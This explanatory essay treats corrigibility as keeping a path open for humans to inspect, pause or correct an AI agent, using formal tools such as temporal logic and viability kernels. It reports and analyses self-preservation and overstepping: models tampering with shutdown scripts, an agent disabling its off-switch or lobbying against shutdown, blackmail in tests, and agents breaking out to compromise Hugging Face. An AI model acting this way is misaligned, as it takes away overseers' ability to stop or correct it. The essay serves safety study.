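# Corrigibility as Keeping a Reachable Path Back to Human Intervention

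## What it means to keep a way back to human intervention

An artificial agent is corrigible if it accepts, and does not undermine, human attempts to correct it or shut it down. The term entered AI safety research in October 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, released a paper on corrigibility, which it described as "a new problem area" in its announcement, *New paper* (2014). People who build a capable AI agent will probably get some of its goals wrong and want to correct them later, but the agent may achieve its existing goals better if nobody changes them.

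One proposal for keeping agents corrigible allows an agent to follow only policies that keep it, at every moment, in a state from which authorised people can still inspect, pause or correct it. This requires more than obedience, because an agent that halts on command may already have started programs on other machines that no command will reach.

### States, actions and policies

In this field, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and repeatedly chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers usually model it with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), the model has a set of possible states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every step. A discount factor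 γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … give a total score of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score.

A state is a full description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. For questions of control, that description must cover the means of stopping the agent, such as whether the stop button's wire still works, whether someone is on duty to press it, and whether copies of the agent are running elsewhere. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) even includes all the information in the universe in the state, and models people and their institutions as processes like the weather. Pressing the stop button is then another event that the agent's actions can make more or less likely. Hudson also includes the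 agent's current goal in the state, so a correction by the developers moves the agent from one state to another.

### Why an agent can gain by avoiding shutdown

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If it runs forever, its score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If somebody switches it off after three steps and it earns nothing more, its score is 2.71. The agent therefore scores higher by preventing the switch-off, as long as it loses less than 7.29 points in doing so. This is true whatever the reward is for, and it doesn't depend on the agent fearing death.

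Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "basic AI drives" made this reasoning well known. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced it to a chess example, in which a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but regards them as irrelevant to most real systems. A machine has the same incentive to avoid correction as to avoid shutdown. Hudson treats shutdown as a special case of a goal change, in which the new goal is to shut down at once.

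Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that the incentive to avoid shutdown holds for most reward functions in a large class of environments. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in room A, in room B, or in the off state, and only its long-run average reward counts. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways. The off state gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the optimal policy avoids it. The more places there are to settle, the smaller the share of assignments in which the off state is best. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where death leads to a single final screen and survival leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour survival even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score. The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments,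 and "most" here means that every permutation of a reward function is weighted equally, whereas designers do not choose reward functions at random.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks that less follows than people suppose, even for goals drawn at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a thing can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources first. Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires has no better than even odds of choosing its own survival, but does find that it is biased towards keeping its desires unchanged and towards choices that leave more choices later. The bias towards keeping its desires is enough to create a problem for corrigibility, since an agent that guards its goals will resist correction whether or not it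 guards its existence. Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even this bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that choosing effective means to one's ends does not require preserving those ends.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, derives the incentive to avoid shutdown without drawing goals from a pool. If a goal takes time to achieve and the agent treats it as settled, a shutdown before the goal is achieved necessarily lowers the agent's success. Clark concedes that this argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. The agent has reason to act on the incentive only if it can make intervention less likely and would gain more than it loses by doing so. The incentive can also reverse for an agent that is unsure of its own objective.

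Tests on real models give some idea of how often such behaviour appears. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews several, including a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the script in 79 out of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 when it had one. Claude and Gemini models almost always let the script run. Newer models still tamper with shutdown scripts. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 40 per cent in tests without added guardrails.

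These situations were staged, so we cannot infer from them how often a model would interfere in ordinary use. They also do not show that any model reasons about its survival. Palisade's researchers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that training that rewards correct final answers may teach models to work around obstacles. This is not very reassuring, because human intervention is an obstacle to finishing the task.

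### The four criteria of 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the paper that MIRI had announced, set out informally what a corrigible agent must do, at a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
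4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

The proposal about reachable states develops from the duty to preserve the programmers' ability to intervene. This duty applies to everything the agent does before anyone tries to shut it down, whereas the duty to tolerate shutdown applies only once someone tries. It covers even actions with no obvious connection to shutdown, such as writing a new program or handing a job to another machine. The agent therefore has to work out where each action could lead and whether people could still step in from there. Soares and colleagues conclude that a corrigible agent may create new agents only if those agents are also corrigible.

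They left open how much effort an agent should put into preserving its ability to be shut down. They noted that "at all costs" would be a bad answer, because an agent could then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The proposal sets a limit by ruling out plans that lose the way back, and the agent picks the best remaining plan for its task. This avoids trading safety against performance, although a limit that demanded complete certainty would bring back the endless checking.

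Soares and colleagues would probably have distrusted such a limit. They argued against designs that leave an agent with an incentive to resist and then block particular ways of resisting. If a toaster is going to burn the bread, they wrote, the remedy is not to add a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. The criticism applies here because an agent whose goal still favours staying on will do best with whichever permitted plan exploits a gap in the definition of "can still intervene". In the proposal's defence, it restricts the states plans may lead to rather than listing forbidden tricks, so it also excludes new tricks that have the same result. But this works only if the description of the state captures the loss of the ability to intervene. If the model records whether the button works but not whether anyone is willing to press it, a plan that frightens the operator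 into doing nothing will be permitted.

This proposal draws on research on shutdown buttons, irreversible side effects and robot control, much of it written with other aims, and has no single founding paper. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has the closest existing wording. It defines a reward for "switch reachability", equal to 1 while the off button works and 0 otherwise, and mentions "shutdown-reachable states". "Oversight-reachable" would be a natural name for states from which people can still intervene, but it is not an established term.

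### Inspecting, pausing and correcting

An authorised person intervenes when they inspect, pause or correct the agent. For example, if an agent pays a small firm's bills, the bookkeeper inspects it when she opens its log to find out why it paid the plumber twice. She pauses it when she suspends all payments over the weekend. She corrects it when she changes the rule that made it treat a reminder as a new invoice.

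The agent can leave one of these open and close another. If it starts keeping its log in a compressed code that nobody in the office can read, the bookkeeper can still suspend payments but can no longer find out what went wrong. If it sets up standing orders at the bank to save itself work, she can read every entry and halt the agent, but the bank will keep sending the money. If it restores its rules from a backup each morning, she can still read the log and pause the agent, but no correction lasts longer than a day. None of these steps requires ill will, and each could look like a way to make the work more efficient.

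Most of the formal literature studies only shutdown. Soares and colleagues call shutdown a brute form of correction, and chose it because it is simple enough to analyse. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) defend the same choice by arguing that a system, once shut down, is unlikely to resist further corrections. That is reasonable, but a proof that people can always switch an agent off does not show that they can tell when they should, or that they can repair and restart it.

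### Obeying a stop, not preventing it, and keeping it possible

An agent can obey every stop command it receives and still work to prevent the next one. In Holtman's example, an agent runs a factory that can make ten cars a step. An electric car always earns it 1 point. A petrol car earns it 2 points until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 points afterwards. The agent therefore makes 20 points a step before the press and 10 after it, because it switches to electric cars as soon as the button is pressed. But before then it can also build nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. This loses it 2 points, while delaying the press by a single step gains it 10. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied whenever it had any power to do so.

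Forcing an agent to obey stop requests can make matters worse by giving it a reason to disable its off-switch. Hudson describes an agent that receives a payoff U if it completes its task and 0 if it stops, and that can unplug its off-switch at a cost c, smaller than U. Suppose the human will want it to stop. If the agent can ignore the request, it does so and collects U, leaving the switch alone. If engineers make requests impossible to ignore, its best move is to unplug the switch beforehand and collect U − c.

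An agent that obeys and has no incentive to interfere with the button may still fail to keep a later stop possible. Carey and Everitt treat the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate variables, because one can occur without the other. An agent that has already created helpers which ignore stop requests may comply with a request while the helpers carry on. Conversely, a person can stop a robot by unplugging it, whatever it has decided, so a stop can remain possible even when the agent would not have obeyed. The proposal protects this lasting possibility, and an agent indifferent to the button has no particular reason to do so.

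### Four questions for any version of the proposal

The requirement that people can still intervene can't be tested until it specifies which people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a study of whether an AI system could legitimately hold public authority, requires that identifiable human institutions hold the power to override the system, and that using it require no abilities those institutions lack. Clark adds another reason to specify who holds the override. These people are few compared with everyone whose welfare the agent might serve, so an agent devoted to general welfare could lose very little, by its own measure, by gaining control over them. They would then still formally hold a veto, but it would no longer constrain the agent.

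It also matters what the path must withstand. A route to the off switch may stay open while the agent does its ordinary work but close once the agent acts to block it. Other agents, intruders and power cuts can also close it, and a guarantee against one of these threats doesn't cover the others.

How long the path lasts also matters, because people need time to notice a problem and agree on what to do. A path that closes in a minute may be worthless to them. The intervention itself can take time too. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has begun to construct a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If the agent lets go of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, and if it must first take down what it has built, parts of the agent have to stay active for hours or days.

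Carey and Everitt prefer a definition based on an agent's behaviour and its consequences, because outsiders can test whether an agent meets it without access to the agent's internals. But behaviour under test is imperfect evidence. In an Anthropic experiment that Chin reviews, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test.

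## How to define and compute the states from which humans can still intervene

"People can still intervene" has at least three reasonable meanings, and even a simple plan can satisfy one but not another. An invented example with seven states shows the differences. A company wants an agent to move its data from an old server to a new one. The company can stop the agent through a channel that runs on the old server. The agent can copy the data in small batches and leave the channel alone. It can unplug the channel to free capacity for the copying. Or it can schedule an irrevocable switch to the new server that will wipe the old one, including the channel, at the next step.

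| State | Situation | Next state if nobody presses stop | Next state if somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | Nothing moved yet, channel working | SLOW, DETACHED or LAST CALL, as the agent chooses | HALTED |
| SLOW | Copying in batches, channel working | DONE | HALTED |
| DONE | All data on the new server, channel working | DONE | HALTED |
| DETACHED | Channel unplugged | DETACHED (wait), SLOW (restore the channel) or LOCKED (delete it) | The same three, because pressing does nothing |
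| LAST CALL | Channel working, wipe due at the next step | LOCKED | HALTED |
| LOCKED | Channel gone, agent still running | LOCKED | LOCKED |
| HALTED | Agent stopped under human control | HALTED | HALTED |

HALTED is the target state, in which the intervention has taken effect. Where the channel works, a press takes effect before the agent's next move.

### Possible, honoured and forceable stops

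A stop is possible from a state if some sequence of moves by the person and the agent leads from there to a target state. The agent honours a stop from a state if its actual policy leads to a target state once a person asks and keeps asking. A stop is forceable from a state if the person has a strategy (a rule for choosing moves as events unfold) that leads to a target state whatever the agent does.

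In symbols, let T be the set of target states, σ a strategy for the person and π a policy for the agent. Write R(s, σ, π) for the statement that σ and π together lead from state s to a state in T. Then:

- a stop is possible from s if there are a σ and a π such that R(s, σ, π);
- the agent honours a stop from s if R(s, σ*, π*), where σ* is the strategy of asking repeatedly and π* is the agent's actual policy;
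- a stop is forceable from s if there is a σ such that, for every π, R(s, σ, π).

In the migration example, a stop is possible from every state except LOCKED. This includes DETACHED, because the agent could restore the channel, after which a press would work. A stop is forceable from START, SLOW, DONE and LAST CALL, and trivially from HALTED, but not from DETACHED, where the agent can wait instead of restoring the channel. Whether the agent honours a stop from DETACHED depends on its policy. A person who keeps pressing will halt the agent in two steps if its policy is to restore the channel at the next step, but will never halt it if its policy is to wait.

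If a stop is forceable and the person makes the right moves, the agent's actual policy leads to a stop, because a forceable stop is guaranteed under every policy. If the actual policy leads to a stop, then a stop is possible. Neither converse holds, as DETACHED shows.

Requiring only that a stop be possible is a weak safeguard against an agent that people don't yet trust, because the stop may depend on the agent's cooperation. Relying on the agent to honour a stop is reasonable when its policy is a short program that engineers can read, but much less reasonable for a trained model, whose policy they know mainly from tests. Forceability requires no assumption about the agent's intentions, but it does require a complete list of the agent's possible moves. If the agent can block the stop channel in a way missing from that list, the proof of forceability doesn't cover it. Requiring a forceable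 stop at every moment also rules out some sensible work, such as having the agent update the stop channel's software, which may require disconnecting the channel for a minute. A forceable stop also doesn't help if the person who could trigger it doesn't, a problem that Carey and Everitt address in their definition of shutdown instructability.

### Adding a deadline and a probability

A stop that arrives next year, or that works one time in ten, is of little use. With a deadline of k steps and a required probability p, a stop is forceable from s if

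max over σ of min over π of Pr(the run enters T within k steps of s) ≥ p.

For a possible stop, we maximise over π as well, instead of minimising over it. For an honoured stop, we use the actual σ and π, so there is nothing to maximise.

Suppose that each press works 99% of the time and that the company requires a 99.9% chance of success within two steps. From SLOW, a person whose first press fails can press again in DONE, so the chance is 1 − 0.01², or 99.99%. From LAST CALL the person can press only once, so the chance is only 99%. From START, if the first press fails and the agent then unplugs the channel, the second press does nothing, so the chance against an arbitrary agent is 99% and START fails the test. If the company can rely on the agent to choose SLOW, the chance from START is 99.99% and START passes. Such a probability is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which moves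 by the agent it allows for.

The deadline covers the time a stop takes after someone asks for it, but people also need time to notice that something is wrong. At LAST CALL they have a single step. If a press takes effect one step after the person sees the state, a press at LAST CALL takes effect in LOCKED, which is too late. With the same delay, people can't force a stop from START either, because the agent can unplug the channel before the press arrives. A model that ignores human reaction time will therefore count too many states as safe.

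### The requirement in temporal logic

These definitions concern one state at a time, whereas the proposal requires that a way back exist at every moment. Engineers who verify software and hardware write requirements of this sort in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events may unfold. In a branch of it called computation tree logic, the requirement that a stop always remain possible is

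AG EF halted.

A stands for "on every course of events", G for "at every moment", E for "on some course of events" and F for "eventually". The formula means that from every state the system can reach, some course of events still leads to a halt.

The formula is false in the migration example because the agent can reach LOCKED. It becomes true if we remove the agent's options of moving to LAST CALL and deleting the channel. It stays true even if the agent then remains in DETACHED forever, because it could still restore the channel. To require that a halt follow every request, we need AG (asked → AF halted), which an agent that waits in DETACHED forever violates.

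A log of what an agent did is not enough to establish that AG EF halted held, because the formula concerns what could have happened from each point. For the same reason, linear temporal logic, which describes one run at a time, has no equivalent formula. Even if all of a company's past migrations went well, it still needs a model of the options its agent had during them.

For forceable stops, EF is too generous, because it counts on the agent's cooperation. Alternating-time temporal logic, an extension designed for systems with several players, replaces it with a statement about what one player can bring about alone:

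AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F halted.

This treats the situation as a game in which the human wins by reaching HALTED and the agent may do anything the model permits. To solve it, we work backwards from the set of target states. We add every state in which the human has a move that leads into the set whatever the agent does, and repeat until no more can be added. With HALTED as the target, the first round adds START, SLOW, DONE and LAST CALL, where a press is enough to reach HALTED. The second round adds nothing, because in DETACHED the agent can reply to any press by waiting. To find the states from which a stop is merely possible, we instead add a state whenever some reply by the agent leads into the set. The second round then adds DETACHED, because it can lead to SLOW.

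### Finding the states where the agent can stay

LAST CALL passes every test so far except the stricter ones on timing and reliability. One press of the button halts the agent, but unless somebody presses it at once, the option disappears, and the agent can do nothing to keep it. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025), a paper on safe reinforcement learning (training by reward), describes the general problem. A designer names a set of failure states to avoid, but some states outside that set inevitably lead into it.

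The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory deals with systems that must stay within limits. The viability kernel is the largest set of states inside which a system can stay for good while a required condition holds. Here the condition is that a stop is possible, or forceable, or whatever else the designers have chosen. When the number of states is finite, a short procedure finds the kernel:

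1. Start with K₀, the set of all states that meet the condition.
2. Delete every state from which each of the agent's moves could lead outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

Kᵢ₊₁ contains the states in Kᵢ from which the agent has at least one move whose possible results all lie in Kᵢ. The definition requires this of all possible results because a result may also depend on chance or on what a person does. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a paper on what makes a system an agent, uses this strict version, in which a move is safe only if every outcome with a probability above zero stays inside the set.

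The first case is forceable stops, where K₀ contains START, SLOW, DONE, LAST CALL and HALTED. The first pass removes LAST CALL, because without a press it can only lead to LOCKED, which is not in K₀. START stays because the agent can choose SLOW, SLOW stays because it leads to DONE, and DONE and HALTED stay because they lead back to themselves. The second pass removes nothing, so the procedure ends.

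For possible stops, K₀ also contains DETACHED. The first pass again deletes LAST CALL but keeps DETACHED, because the agent can wait there or restore the channel.

| State | Stop possible | In the kernel for possible stops | Stop forceable | In the kernel for forceable stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SLOW | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DONE | yes | yes | yes | yes |
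| DETACHED | yes | yes | no | no |
| LAST CALL | yes | no | yes | no |
| LOCKED | no | no | no | no |
| HALTED | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The kernel also determines which moves the agent may make. If the agent must keep a stop forceable, it can move from START only to SLOW. If it must keep a stop possible, it may also unplug the channel, as long as it never deletes the channel. Aubin used the term "regulation map" for a rule that lists the moves that keep a system viable, as Marín and Chaudhary (2026) explain in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, which presents their design for software that supervises AI agents.

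The procedure always ends, because each pass either deletes a state or is the last. Tsiokos, who credits Aubin and the logician Alfred Tarski, gives the number of states as the limit on the number of passes. If the condition holds throughout a set, and from every state in it the agent has a move that stays in the set, the procedure never deletes any of that set. The whole set is in K₀, and as long as all of it remains, every state in it still has its safe move and survives the next pass. The states left at the end therefore include every such set, so there is a largest one.

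Repeating the deletion matters when the wipe becomes unavoidable before it happens. Suppose the agent can start a ten-step countdown to the wipe that it can't cancel. The first pass deletes the final step of the countdown, the second deletes the step before it, and ten passes delete the whole countdown, so the agent may not start it. If the agent can cancel at any point before the final step, the passes delete only that step.

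This may seem too strict, since people have ten chances to press during the countdown. Stopping the procedure early makes it less strict. After n passes, the remaining states are exactly those from which the agent can keep the condition true for at least n more steps, so a company that wants a way back for only a month can stop after a month's worth of passes. Viability theory has a related tool, the exit function, which gives the time until a system leaves the permitted set.

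### What the answer leaves to the model

The result for LAST CALL depends on the agent being unable to halt itself there. If it could, the state would have a second move, to HALTED, and would stay in the kernel. Marín and Chaudhary design their supervising software around such a move. The software may tighten an agent's limits or stop the agent, but may never loosen the limits, so it always has a permitted action left. They use this to prove that their kernel is never empty. The proof is sound but limited, because it counts stopping as a success. They say they have not yet tested their hypothesis that an agent can keep working within its limits without being stopped. Being able to stop also doesn't make an agent safe where an abrupt stop does damage.

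Running out of resources can close a path, just as deletion can. Tsiokos includes a budget in the state and permits only actions that the agent has enough budget for. Suppose restoring the channel from DETACHED uses three credits and each step of waiting uses one. With five credits left, the agent may wait or restore. With three, waiting would leave it too few credits to restore the channel, so the kernel permits only restoring. A model without the budget would let the agent wait until it could no longer restore the channel.

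Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for systems such as production lines, uses a similar construction. A supervisor watches a system and can forbid some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. The designer marks certain states, usually those in which a job is complete. The supervised system is nonblocking if, from every state it can reach, some sequence of events leads to a marked state. If HALTED is the only marked state, nonblocking is the same requirement as AG EF halted.

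Supervisory control theory provides a method for finding the least restrictive supervisor that meets the requirement. In the migration example, the method first removes LOCKED, because no marked state can be reached from it. The supervisor can forbid the agent to delete the channel but can't prevent a wipe that is already under way, so the method also removes LAST CALL and the move that leads to it. This leaves the same set as the kernel for possible stops. If the supervisor could prevent the wipe, LAST CALL would remain, because the agent could stay there until someone intervened. The designer must therefore decide, for every event, whether anything can prevent it, and a single mistake can change the result.

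All of these methods need a list of states, and for real agents the list is enormous. Forty yes-or-no facts about a computer system give about 1.1 trillion combinations. The problem is even harder for an agent that can write and run arbitrary programs, because no procedure can determine for every such agent whether humans can still intervene. In practice, engineers would have to compute the kernel for a simplified model, and the guarantee would apply to the real agent only to the extent that the model is accurate.

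### Risk over a whole run

If the rule requires every possible outcome to stay inside the set, one unlikely accident can remove most states from the kernel. Suppose each step carries a one-in-a-billion chance that a fire destroys the stop channel and leaves the agent running. Every move from START, SLOW or DONE could then lead to LOCKED, so the procedure deletes all three states. Only HALTED survives, which means the company can satisfy the rule only by not running the agent. A usable rule therefore has to accept some risk of losing the ability to intervene.

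Limiting the risk at each step doesn't keep the total risk low, because small risks add up. If each step has a 0.1% chance of permanently losing the way back to human intervention, the chance of still having it after 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that takes a step every few seconds reaches 1,000 steps within hours.

Massiani and colleagues define one such limit. They call a policy δ-safe if it gives each move that leaves the kernel a probability of at most δ. Suppose the agent has 1,000 servers to migrate and passes through START each time, where two of its three moves leave the kernel for forceable stops. If δ is 0.05%, the agent can choose each of those two moves with a probability of 0.05%, which adds up to 0.1% per server. That again gives it only a 37% chance of finishing without a loss, even though it satisfies the limit every time.

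Setting a limit on the total risk for the whole run avoids this. Let V₀(s) be 1 if the stop is forceable from s and 0 otherwise. If the stop is forceable from s, let Vₙ₊₁(s) be the highest expected value of Vₙ at the next state that the agent can achieve by its choice of move. Otherwise, let Vₙ₊₁(s) be 0. Then Vₙ(s) is the agent's best chance of keeping a stop forceable throughout the next n steps. The designers choose an acceptable total risk ε and permit only plans that keep a stop forceable throughout the run with probability at least 1 − ε. If a total risk of 1% is spread equally over 1,000 steps, each step may carry a risk of about 0.001%, a hundredth of the risk per step in the example above.

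The risk doesn't have to be the same at every step. If the total limit is 1% over 1,000 steps, an agent that has to restart the stop channel once, at a risk of 0.5%, can do so as long as the other 999 steps together add no more than 0.5%. A flat limit of 0.001% per step would forbid the restart even though the total risk is acceptable.

The risk budget must also cover the whole period people care about. An agent that makes a new plan every Monday and allows itself a 1% risk each time runs a risk of about 41% over a year. A hundred copies with a 1% risk each have a 63% chance of at least one loss, if their risks are independent. Over an unlimited run, any constant risk eventually leads to a loss, so designers can either promise a way back for a stated period or make the risk shrink over time.

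### A limit on the agent, or its goal

Once designers have computed the kernel, they can use it as a constraint by allowing the agent only moves that stay inside it. Suppose that from START, the route through LAST CALL is worth 100 points to the agent and the route through SLOW is worth 60. An agent that must keep humans able to force a stop takes SLOW, and it would do so even if the route through LAST CALL were worth a million points.

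A penalty gives less protection. Suppose the agent loses p points on entering LOCKED, two moves after START, and discounts the second move by a factor of 0.9. It takes the safe route only if 0.9p exceeds 40, so p must be above 44.4. If the fast route is worth 200 points, a penalty of 50 won't stop the agent from entering LOCKED, where humans can no longer intervene.

Penalties are nonetheless popular, because ordinary training methods can handle them. Massiani and colleagues examine how closely a penalty can imitate a constraint. Earlier work had shown that a large enough penalty is equivalent to a constraint for an agent that only maximises its reward. Many training methods also give the agent a bonus for varying its actions. With that bonus, every action keeps some probability, so no finite penalty reproduces the constrained policy exactly, though a larger penalty can bring the agent as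 close to it as the designer wants. Above a certain penalty size, the most likely action in each state is the one the constrained agent would favour, so a designer can train with the bonus and then have the agent always take its most likely action.

In a simulated grid with a cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that a larger bonus also led agents to avoid places where few actions were safe. The agents took longer routes further from the edge, so they could withstand more random errors in their movements. START is precarious by this measure, because only one of its three moves keeps it possible to force a stop. This margin protects against random errors, but an agent looking for a way around the constraint would choose unsafe moves deliberately.

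*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI systems, so that their overriding goal is to give certain people, called their principals, the power to guide, correct and control them. This goes much further than a constraint or a penalty. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Max Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that keeps its principal in charge even when it has become more powerful than the principal. This requires more than a reachable target state, because the principal must know what is happening, be able to intervene and be able to fix the agent's mistakes.

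Harms's main argument for a single goal is that any second goal, even making the world better, brings back the incentive to resist shutdown. A constraint doesn't remove the conflict, since the agent in the migration example still prefers the route through LAST CALL. An agent that cares only about corrigibility has no such preference. Harms also hopes that people could survive training that instilled the goal imperfectly, because the agent might still point out its own flaws, which people could then repair. No experiment has yet confirmed this, and Harms would rather developers slowed down than relied on it.

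Harms thinks such an agent would still do useful work, because carrying out an instruction is a way of letting the principal correct what it does. The agent's goal has to be that people can stop it, whether or not they do, because an agent with the goal of being in HALTED would shut itself down at once, or behave alarmingly until someone shut it down.

One advantage of a goal over a constraint is that it still guides the agent once it is outside the kernel for forceable stops. Suppose a loose cable disconnects the channel and puts the agent in DETACHED, which is outside the kernel. A constraint to stay inside doesn't specify what to do next, so designers have to add a separate rule for getting back. An agent with the goal of keeping people in control would restore the channel without that rule.

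The main objection to making this a goal is that the agent might protect people's control over it by controlling them. The person at the button could fall ill, resign or unplug the channel by mistake. Suppose the probability that people can still force a stop is 99.9% if the agent leaves her alone and 99.99% if it locks her in the control room. An agent that maximises this probability would lock her in, but one that only has to keep it above 99% has no reason to, because both plans are allowed and guarding her doesn't help it move data.

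Harms replies that the goal is the person's power over the agent, which the agent would reduce by taking choices away from that person. In one of Harms's examples, a principal gets drunk on Friday nights and is then less able to correct the agent. The agent could keep him available by secretly drugging him so that he loses his taste for alcohol. Harms thinks a corrigible agent would refuse, because drugging him would shift power from him to the agent. The agent would instead tell him its concern and accept his answer.

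The reply shows what the goal ought to be, but the goal is hard to state precisely, as Harms found when trying to write a formula for power. The formula assumes people's wishes are drawn at random from a fixed list, and it compares two cases. In the first, a person's order doesn't come from their real wish, and we measure how well the outcome suits somebody who does want what was ordered. In the second, the order matches the person's wish, and we measure how well the outcome suits somebody whose wish is drawn separately. The person's power is the first measurement minus the second.

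Suppose half of all people want A and half want B. Getting what they want is worth 1 to them, getting the other thing is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −10 to everybody. An agent that carries out every order scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A second agent can tell what people really want, and ruins the world whenever the order matches it. In the first term of the score, the two match by chance half the time, which gives an average of −4.5. In the second term they always match, which gives −10. This agent therefore scores −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5, compared with 0.5 for the obedient agent. Since real people mostly ask for what they want, the higher-scoring agent would ruin the world in practice. Harms discovered the flaw after publishing the formula and no longer recommends it.

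The objection about restraining people also applies to a constraint. If the only person who can press the button takes a week's holiday, the probability of a stop may fall below 99% for every plan that respects her freedom, and locking her in then becomes the best permitted plan. Part of a remedy, drawn from supervisory control theory, is to class her leaving as an event that the supervisor may not forbid. But this doesn't stop the agent from locking a door, because that is its own action. The designers would also have to count a locked-in operator as a failure in its own right, so that when she leaves, the agent may only stop work until someone takes her place.

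## Abortable plans and the difference between stopping and undoing

In the migration example, HALTED means only that the agent has stopped under human control. Processes the agent has already started may keep running. If the agent in LAST CALL has handed the wipe to the old server's scheduler, pressing the button halts the agent, but the server still wipes itself a moment later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives a more exotic example in *Abortable plans*, a short note last edited in March 2016. People tell an AI to paint a car pink, and it starts by building microscopic machines that copy themselves and do the painting. A shutdown button would make the AI suspend itself, but might have no effect on the machines. Yudkowsky therefore describes an abort button. An AI with one would build the machines so that they and all their copies quietly self-destruct on instruction. A plan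 is abortable if, whenever people call it off, the work done so far and the abort together have very little effect on the world.

The agent has to prepare for the abort before anyone asks for it, because nobody can add a self-destruct mechanism to the machines once they have spread. As in the migration example, the agent must stay in states from which a target state is reachable, but this target is more demanding than HALTED.

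### What the path should lead to

There are at least three possible targets, from weakest to strongest:

1. The agent has halted.
2. The agent has halted, and so has everything it set in motion.
3. All of that has halted, and the situation is as it was before the agent started.

Any state that meets a stronger target also meets the weaker ones. Strengthening the target can therefore only shrink the kernel or leave it unchanged, and it never gives the agent new permitted moves.

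The pink car shows why halting the agent may not be enough. A real incident raised a related problem in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and hundreds of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the agents' actions on its systems, but only OpenAI could halt the agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) had already recommended tracking every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated to other agents.

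An agent could even do damage to stay halted. *Shutdown utility function*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a hypothetical agent that builds a second agent to make absolutely sure nobody switches the first one back on. The second agent converts all available matter into safeguards while the first stays off, as its designers wanted.

Halting everything may not be enough either. Suppose the agent moves the company's customer records in batches and deletes each batch from the old server as it goes. If everything stops halfway, half the records are on each server and the company can't serve its customers from either. Nothing is getting worse, but somebody still has to put the records back together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this work in its definition of interruptibility, which requires that operators be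 able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. It makes whoever controls the agent's computing environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

The strongest target, exact restoration, can go wrong if an agent takes it literally. Restoring the company's computers exactly would erase the log that explains why somebody had to stop the agent. Arbital calls for an abort that preserves the log files. In a worse case from Arbital's *Low impact*, an agent cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate at its old level. The abort should therefore undo only some changes, and a rule for choosing them correctly has to reflect what people value. Yudkowsky's "very low net impact" does not require exact restoration, but it needs a measure of impact that excludes the right things.

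### Who can call off the plan

Yudkowsky's note doesn't specify who may give the abort instruction. In the example, the instruction goes to the AI, which then triggers the machines' self-destruction with as little further action as possible. The abort therefore works only if the AI complies. To force an abort without the AI's cooperation, people would need their own way to signal the machines and a reason to believe the machines will respond. If finishing the paint job serves the AI's goal, the AI has an incentive to build machines that ignore the signal.

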